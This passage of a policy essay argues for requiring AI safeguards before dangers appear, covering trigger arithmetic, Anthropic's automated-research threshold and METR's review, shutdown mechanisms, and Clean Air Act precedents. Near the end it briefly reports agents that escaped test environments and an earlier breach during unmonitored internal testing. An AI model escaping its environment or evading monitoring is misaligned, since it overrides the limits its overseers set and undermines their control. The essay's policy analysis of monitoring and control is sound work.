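On 18 September 2026, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). He also asked the federal government to regulate AI more strictly (Cirrone, 2026, *Newsom advances AI 'kill switch' mandate under new California executive order*). But companies do not yet have to build a way to shut their models down. The order asks experts to consider one, along with independent audits (CBS News, 2026, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). Five days later, Newsom announced experts to help carry out the order (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*). In November, Wiener won election to Congress (The Information, *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress*).

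This history only partly fits the Collingridge dilemma. The industry was strong enough to stop one bill and weaken the next, but it could not prevent the debate from reopening after a serious incident. The failed bill did not discredit the idea either, though it never took effect, so nobody had to comply with it. Still, two years after the veto, California has experts studying a shutdown duty that developers could have been meeting since about 2025. For a safeguard with a four-year lead time, a delay like that would be a serious problem.

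### Building resilience instead

Some critics of early restrictions want extensive early preparation. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative technology and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they do not assume it will end in a superintelligence that overcomes every obstacle. They think AI will affect society only as fast as people and organisations change, which is slowly. This gives institutions time to matter, in their view, but those institutions need serious reform. They favour many kinds of defence and consider resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it, the most neglected.

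In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger justification for a government measure the more it has of three features: it acts on harm that nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Limits on which models a company may release usually have at least the first two. Such limits also delay access only briefly, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

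Resilience works wherever the attack comes from. Hospitals, schools and power companies can have experts search their systems for weaknesses, and pay people who report flaws. Firms that make synthetic DNA can screen their orders for dangerous sequences. According to the paper, software has been finding security flaws faster than any human for years, and defenders coped by using the same tools, though the change was painful and attackers had the upper hand for a while.

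Much of this is safety capacity in the sense used here. Training a hospital's security staff takes time and is most useful if finished before an attack. Kapoor and Narayanan say that governments can start work on biological threats now. They therefore disagree with the supporters of SB 1047 less about whether to prepare early than about who should prepare and who should pay.

Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest when applied to misuse. Rescorla likewise considers it impractical to stop sophisticated users from misusing models, since they can turn to open ones, and recommends dealing with the effects downstream. The argument is weaker for accidents that start inside a developer, which are no longer hypothetical after the July breach. A legislature could use ordinary law to require the company responsible to monitor its internal tests, so the measure needs no special justification under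 Kapoor and Narayanan's criteria. They also count transparency and audits among the measures that both camps can support.

Resilience can also be deferred. It depends on many agencies, budgets and private organisations acting together, and Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the US government has done little so far. A hospital that neglects its security saves money now, as does a carmaker that leaves out a camera. Relying on resilience alone would mean depending on thousands of organisations that may put off their safeguards, rather than on a few companies that may do so.

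Kapoor and colleagues' plan to measure AI progress on long, open-ended tasks could help either approach. Better measurement gives more warning, which reduces *Y* and therefore how much capacity anyone has to build before knowing whether it will be needed.

### Which safeguards to require early

The case for an early requirement is strong when a safeguard would otherwise arrive late and would still be useful if the technology changed. These two conditions separate the main candidates fairly clearly:

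| Safeguard | Would it arrive late? | Would it survive a change in technology? | Case for requiring it early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected logs of what agents do | Yes, since nobody can record the past | Yes | Strong |
| Sites, power and vetted staff for secure data centres | Yes, by years | Mostly | Strong for the leading developers |
| Safety research | Yes, since knowledge takes time to build up | Partly | Fairly strong |
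| Screening of synthetic DNA orders | Yes, if suppliers wait for an attack | Yes, whichever model an attacker uses | Strong, though the duty falls on other firms |
| Means to shut down a developer's own models | Perhaps not by much | Yes | Moderate |
| A particular filter or monitoring method | Usually not, once the equipment and staff exist | Often not | Weak |

Logs are the easiest to justify requiring early because they are cheap and can't be recreated later. Secure sites are harder to justify because they cost enough that a government should be fairly confident about the danger before requiring them.

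A shutdown mechanism has a modest cost and is clearly useful when agents run on the developer's own machines. It can't stop copies that other people have downloaded, and it doesn't help if the staff on duty decide to let the system run.

Requiring a safety feature early can be a mistake even when the danger is serious, as with filters. Rescorla describes the guardrails on hosted models as modestly effective, in a continuing contest between attackers and defenders. A law that required one filtering method could force companies to maintain it after attackers had learned to defeat it. A company can quickly replace a filter on its own servers, so it loses little by waiting for a better one if it already has the people and records to notice when the old one fails.

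The case for requiring safety capacity early is also weak when no product yet reliably reaches the required performance, as in the hardest tests of the postponed braking standard. When a feature burdens users directly, as the interlock did drivers, a trial before the requirement is usually worth the time.

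## How an early requirement could be written

A legislature that decides to require safety capacity early must still decide what triggers the duty, what companies must then have, how long they have to comply, and what happens to a company that fails to. A weakness in any one of these can make the others ineffective. The airbag rule set a demanding standard, but its deadline kept changing, and California's SB 53 has penalties but no minimum level of security.

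### The arithmetic of a trigger

A capability trigger has to come early enough for companies to finish the safeguard before AI reaches the dangerous level. If an ability grows at a steady rate, the duty should start at

**danger level ÷ 2^(L ÷ d)**

where *L* is the number of months from the trigger to a working safeguard and *d* is the number of months the ability takes to double.

Suppose a safeguard takes 36 months to build and the ability it guards against doubles every six months. The ability will double six times during construction, growing 64-fold, so the trigger must fire at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level. If officials start writing the rule only when the trigger fires, and need 24 months to do it, the ability will double ten times before the safeguard is ready, so the trigger must fire at about one thousandth of the dangerous level.

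If the danger begins when a model can complete a project that would take an expert 1,000 hours, the duty has to start when models can complete projects of about 16 hours, or of one hour if the rule is still unwritten. Few legislators would see a threat in a model that can do an hour's work. If they pass the rule in advance, with the trigger already in it, the duty can start at about 16 hours instead.

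If a government waits until it observes the danger, it gets the safeguard three years later, when the ability is 64 times the dangerous level. Waiting does much less harm when the safeguard is quick to build. A requirement for a filter that takes one month to build could trigger at 89 percent of the dangerous level.

The answer also depends heavily on the growth rate. *METR Time Horizons* measures the length of the tasks that AI models can complete by how long those tasks take a person. By this measure, task length grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year more recently.

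| Growth in ability | Trigger, 36 months ahead | Trigger, 60 months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Threefold a year | 1/27 | 1/243 |
| Doubling every six months | 1/64 | 1/1,024 |
| Tenfold a year | 1/1,000 | 1/100,000 |

If a law set the trigger at one sixty-fourth of the ability level at which the safeguard is needed, and the ability then grew tenfold a year, the safeguard would be ready 14 months late. If the ability grew threefold a year, the safeguard would be ready nine months early.

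Early triggers cause false alarms because progress may stop before it reaches the dangerous level. If each doubling had a 10 percent chance of never happening, an ability at one sixty-fourth of that level would have a 53 percent chance of reaching it. At one thousandth, the chance would be only 35 percent. Preparing early can still be worth the cost. In the earlier example of the secure data centre, building early paid off whenever the chance of needing it was above about 7 percent. But if a government orders expensive preparations for dangers that never come, people may ignore its next warning.

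Staged triggers reduce that problem. The law could require sites and power supplies at one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level, trained staff at one eighth if they take 18 months to prepare, and software at one half if it takes six months. Anthropic similarly suggests in its safety policy that earlier or more easily measured thresholds could trigger less demanding measures.

However, it is difficult to measure how far a model is from a danger. Anthropic's first policy called for a safety margin based on a sixfold increase in the scale of its models. In 2024 Anthropic acknowledged that its methods could not predict such a margin with confidence and that it had relied partly on rough estimates. A 64-fold margin would presumably be harder to predict.

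The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by setting a threshold that companies can measure. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and developers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass that figure. They usually know this before training starts. The drawback, which Governor Newsom raised when he vetoed SB 1047, is that a model's size is a crude guide to how dangerous it is.

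### Anthropic's threshold for faster AI progress

Anthropic has a trigger for AI that speeds up AI research, and it can be met on the basis of a forecast. The company counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The trigger is also met if AI progress doubles in speed, so that one year brings as much as two did before. For example, if models had been improving ninefold a year on a combined measure of computing power and better methods, they would have to improve 81-fold in a year. The doubling counts only if it is plausible that automated research caused much of it, and likely that the trend will lead to even faster progress.

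Anthropic only needs to "observe or expect" the doubling. On 10 November 2026 it stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier it had judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that both statements can be true because the filing is about where the company's research is heading, while the earlier judgement is about a single model.

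The case for including expectations is that measurements come late, since the research behind faster progress is finished by the time a benchmark shows it. Anthropic added to its filing on 2 November that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

Measurements can also be too imprecise to show whether a company has crossed a threshold. In August Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, the independent evaluator METR calculated from the company's private figures that it was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the threshold, though it agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the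 models had not crossed it. METR also estimated that, by October 2026, progress at Anthropic was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the plausible range as about 1.3 to 3 times. If a requirement took effect only after proof that the threshold had been crossed, a range this wide could let a company dispute the matter for a long time.

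But outsiders can't easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions covered forecasts for future models, and the filing does not state which models Anthropic means or how much acceleration it expects. Anthropic used its discretion to declare the threshold met, but another company could just as easily forecast no acceleration. A law with this kind of trigger would therefore have to give evaluators access to the forecasts and let someone outside the company make the final decision.

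The requirement could also apply whenever a developer cannot rule out that a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic has done something similar. In February 2026 it reported that ruling out that a model had crossed its earlier research threshold was becoming harder and more subjective. It had already promised to report on sabotage risk for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not it crossed the threshold.

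Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to less than the name might suggest. Besides researching stronger security, the company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for dangerous behaviour by staff or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically and have outsiders review its reports on all this. GovAI describes this as a commitment to pursue the goals in a published roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, not "hard commitments", and nothing in the plan requires it to slow down.

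A company can also change a threshold it set for itself. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a seemingly harmless way, and to be careful with a model that is obviously risky but technically below it. A legislature can change its requirements too, as the history of airbags shows, but it has to do so in public.

This threshold matters for every other trigger because it measures the growth rate used to set them. If the doubling time fell from six months to three, the ability would double 12 times instead of six while a company built a 36-month safeguard. The trigger would have to move from one sixty-fourth of the dangerous level to about one four-thousandth.

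### What the rule should demand

A rule can prescribe equipment, as the seat belt interlock rule did, or set a performance standard and let firms decide how to meet it, as the braking rule does. Officials can easily check whether a product has a prescribed device, but the rule may keep a poor design in use. A performance standard leaves room for better designs if the test is good, but a bad test can do harm, as the federal airbag test did.

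Some AI safeguards cannot be tested in practice, because nobody can stage, for example, a billion-dollar attack by a foreign state to see whether a data centre withstands it. In these cases, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that its systems are safe. It concedes that companies may differ widely on what makes a good argument, and thinks outside bodies should ultimately decide which arguments are adequate. Without such bodies, this approach would mostly reward persuasive writing. A list of required measures is probably a better starting point for security against states, since inspectors can at least confirm that a site has an isolated network and vetted staff.

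A rule can also require *reserve capacity*, which means being ready to install a safeguard within a set time. For the 36-month safeguard, a company might have to complete 30 months of the work in advance. The order to finish the safeguard and switch it on could then wait until the ability reached half the dangerous level. A false alarm would waste the preparations but would not make researchers work under strict security for years.

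Reserve capacity needs regular drills, because a company could otherwise claim to be ready when it is not. The rule should also state who has to switch the safeguard on and when. OpenAI had suitable monitoring, but its July breach happened because nobody had switched the monitoring on for that test.

### The Clean Air Act's car standards

The best-known technology-forcing standards are the exhaust limits that the US Congress wrote into the Clean Air Act in December 1970. New cars had to emit 90 percent less carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel (hydrocarbons) than 1970 models by the 1975 model year. Nitrogen oxides had to fall by 90 percent from their 1971 level by 1976. Carmakers did not yet know how to meet these limits in mass-produced cars.

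Congress allowed the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to postpone each deadline by only one year. To get the extra year, a carmaker had to show that it had tried in good faith to comply and that the technology was not available. The EPA refused the first requests in 1972. In February 1973 a federal appeals court told it to reconsider, partly because the judges thought a mistaken refusal, which could shut down a large carmaker, would be worse than a mistaken extension.

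The EPA granted the one-year delay in April 1973 but set interim limits, with stricter ones for California. To meet them, carmakers put catalytic converters, which clean the exhaust after it leaves the engine, in most of their 1975 models. Congress postponed the final limits again in 1974, during the energy crisis. The EPA postponed them in 1975 because it feared that converters would emit sulphuric acid, and Congress set later dates in 1977.

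| Pollutant | Original model year | When the limit took effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrocarbons | 1975 | 1980 |
| Carbon monoxide | 1975 | 1981, with waivers for some models until 1983 |
| Nitrogen oxides | 1976 | A weaker limit in 1981; the original one phased in from 1994 |

Two of the three limits therefore arrived five or six years late, but at their original strength. Airbags took far longer. One likely reason the emission limits came sooner is that the EPA's extension included interim limits, so carmakers had to install something in 1975. NHTSA's proposed extension for automatic braking has no interim requirement. Honda also showed that a new engine could meet the 1975 limits without a converter, which made it hard to call them impossible, although Honda's cars were much smaller than Detroit's.

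The weakest part of the Act was the penalty. A carmaker could be fined up to $10,000 for each car it sold that did not meet the limits, which was more than most cars cost. Enforcing the fine could have closed a company with hundreds of thousands of workers, so carmakers had reason to expect more time to comply instead.

In 1977 Congress tried a milder penalty for makers of heavy engines, such as those in lorries. A maker that missed certain standards could keep selling if it paid a charge that removed its advantage over compliant rivals. The charge rose over time, and the government could realistically collect it. The compulsory insurance that Trout proposes for AI catastrophes could have a similar effect if insurers charged unprepared companies more.

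Exhaust limits had one advantage that most AI rules lack: inspectors could measure the result with a standard test.

### When a weak rule makes products less safe

A rule also has to bind the right companies. For many AI products, one company builds a general-purpose model and a specialist company adapts it for a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows how regulating only the specialist can reduce safety, even though the specialist knows how people will use the product.

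In the simplest version of their model, the two firms agree how to share the revenue, the creator makes the model safe to some level, and the specialist then adds more safety. Revenue equals the final level of safety, and each firm's cost is the square of the amount it adds. With the revenue split equally, their formulas give these results:

| Minimum safety required | Creator adds | Final safety | Creator's profit | Specialist's profit |
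|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 0.49 from the specialist | 0 | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.005 |
| 1 from the specialist | 0.29 | 1 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 from the creator, 1 from the specialist | 0.50 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Without a rule, the specialist adds 0.25 to whatever safety level it receives, so any safety work the creator skips makes the final product less safe and reduces both firms' revenue. With a minimum of 0.49, if the creator does nothing, the specialist must supply the whole 0.49 itself, and it still earns just enough to stay in business. The creator then saves its entire cost and loses almost no revenue.

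With these numbers, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 that applies only to the specialist lowers safety by up to a quarter, while a minimum of 0.5 or more cannot lower it. A strict rule on the specialist alone makes the product safe, but the creator takes all the profit. When the rule applies to both firms, safety doubles and both earn more than without it. Neither firm could rely on the other's promise to do the extra work, so the rule helps them as a law would help the two carmakers.

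Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split of revenue that gives each firm a share, some weak minimum backfires in this way. They also find this effect in simulations where firms choose performance as well as safety.

Tsoy's model of a provider and its competing customers does not show the effect. Tsoy attributes the difference to the simplified costs and lack of direct competition between specialists in the earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, but the formulas suggest a more specific reason. In Tsoy's model, the customer firms bring the product up to the same total level of safety whenever the provider supplies less than that. A legal minimum below that level changes nothing, because the firms would have exceeded it anyway, and a higher one never reduces anyone's investment. In the earlier model, the specialist adds a fixed amount to whatever safety it receives, so it makes up for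 a provider supplying less only when the legal minimum requires it to.

The choice between the models depends on whether the specialist would make up for missing safety work without being required to. A travel agency might do so for errors that cost it money but not for dangers to outsiders, and it cannot secure weights it does not hold. The duty to address such dangers therefore has to fall on the developer. Tsoy's model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes perfect enforcement, so the lack of backfiring in it offers little reassurance about severe risks. Europe has avoided the worst arrangement for now, because its duties for developers of general-purpose models are in force while those for high-risk uses are postponed.

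### Powers that already exist

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine their developers. The Next Web reported that month that the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, the maximum is €1.2 billion, which is enough to matter even compared with the cost of a secure data centre. But a company will discount that figure according to how likely it thinks the Commission is to impose it.

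The Commission may soon test these powers. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month, over agents that escaped from test environments. The Commission can impose severe penalties for a failure, but it may struggle to prove one because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests, and the Act doesn't define the level of security it requires.

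The United States has no equivalent federal power, and companies and safety advocates disagree about what form one should take. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already in Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft would override some state laws, but Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. The draft also would not require evaluators to be licensed, which might help a young profession grow but would make it easier for a developer to pick a lenient evaluator.

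Under the draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A high bar protects companies from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons, and a court order can stop a release quickly. But requiring the risk to be "imminent" means the government could act only when a model had almost reached the dangerous level. Work on a safeguard that takes 36 months to build would have to start that far in advance, so the bill would need a separate duty to prepare, with a much earlier trigger.
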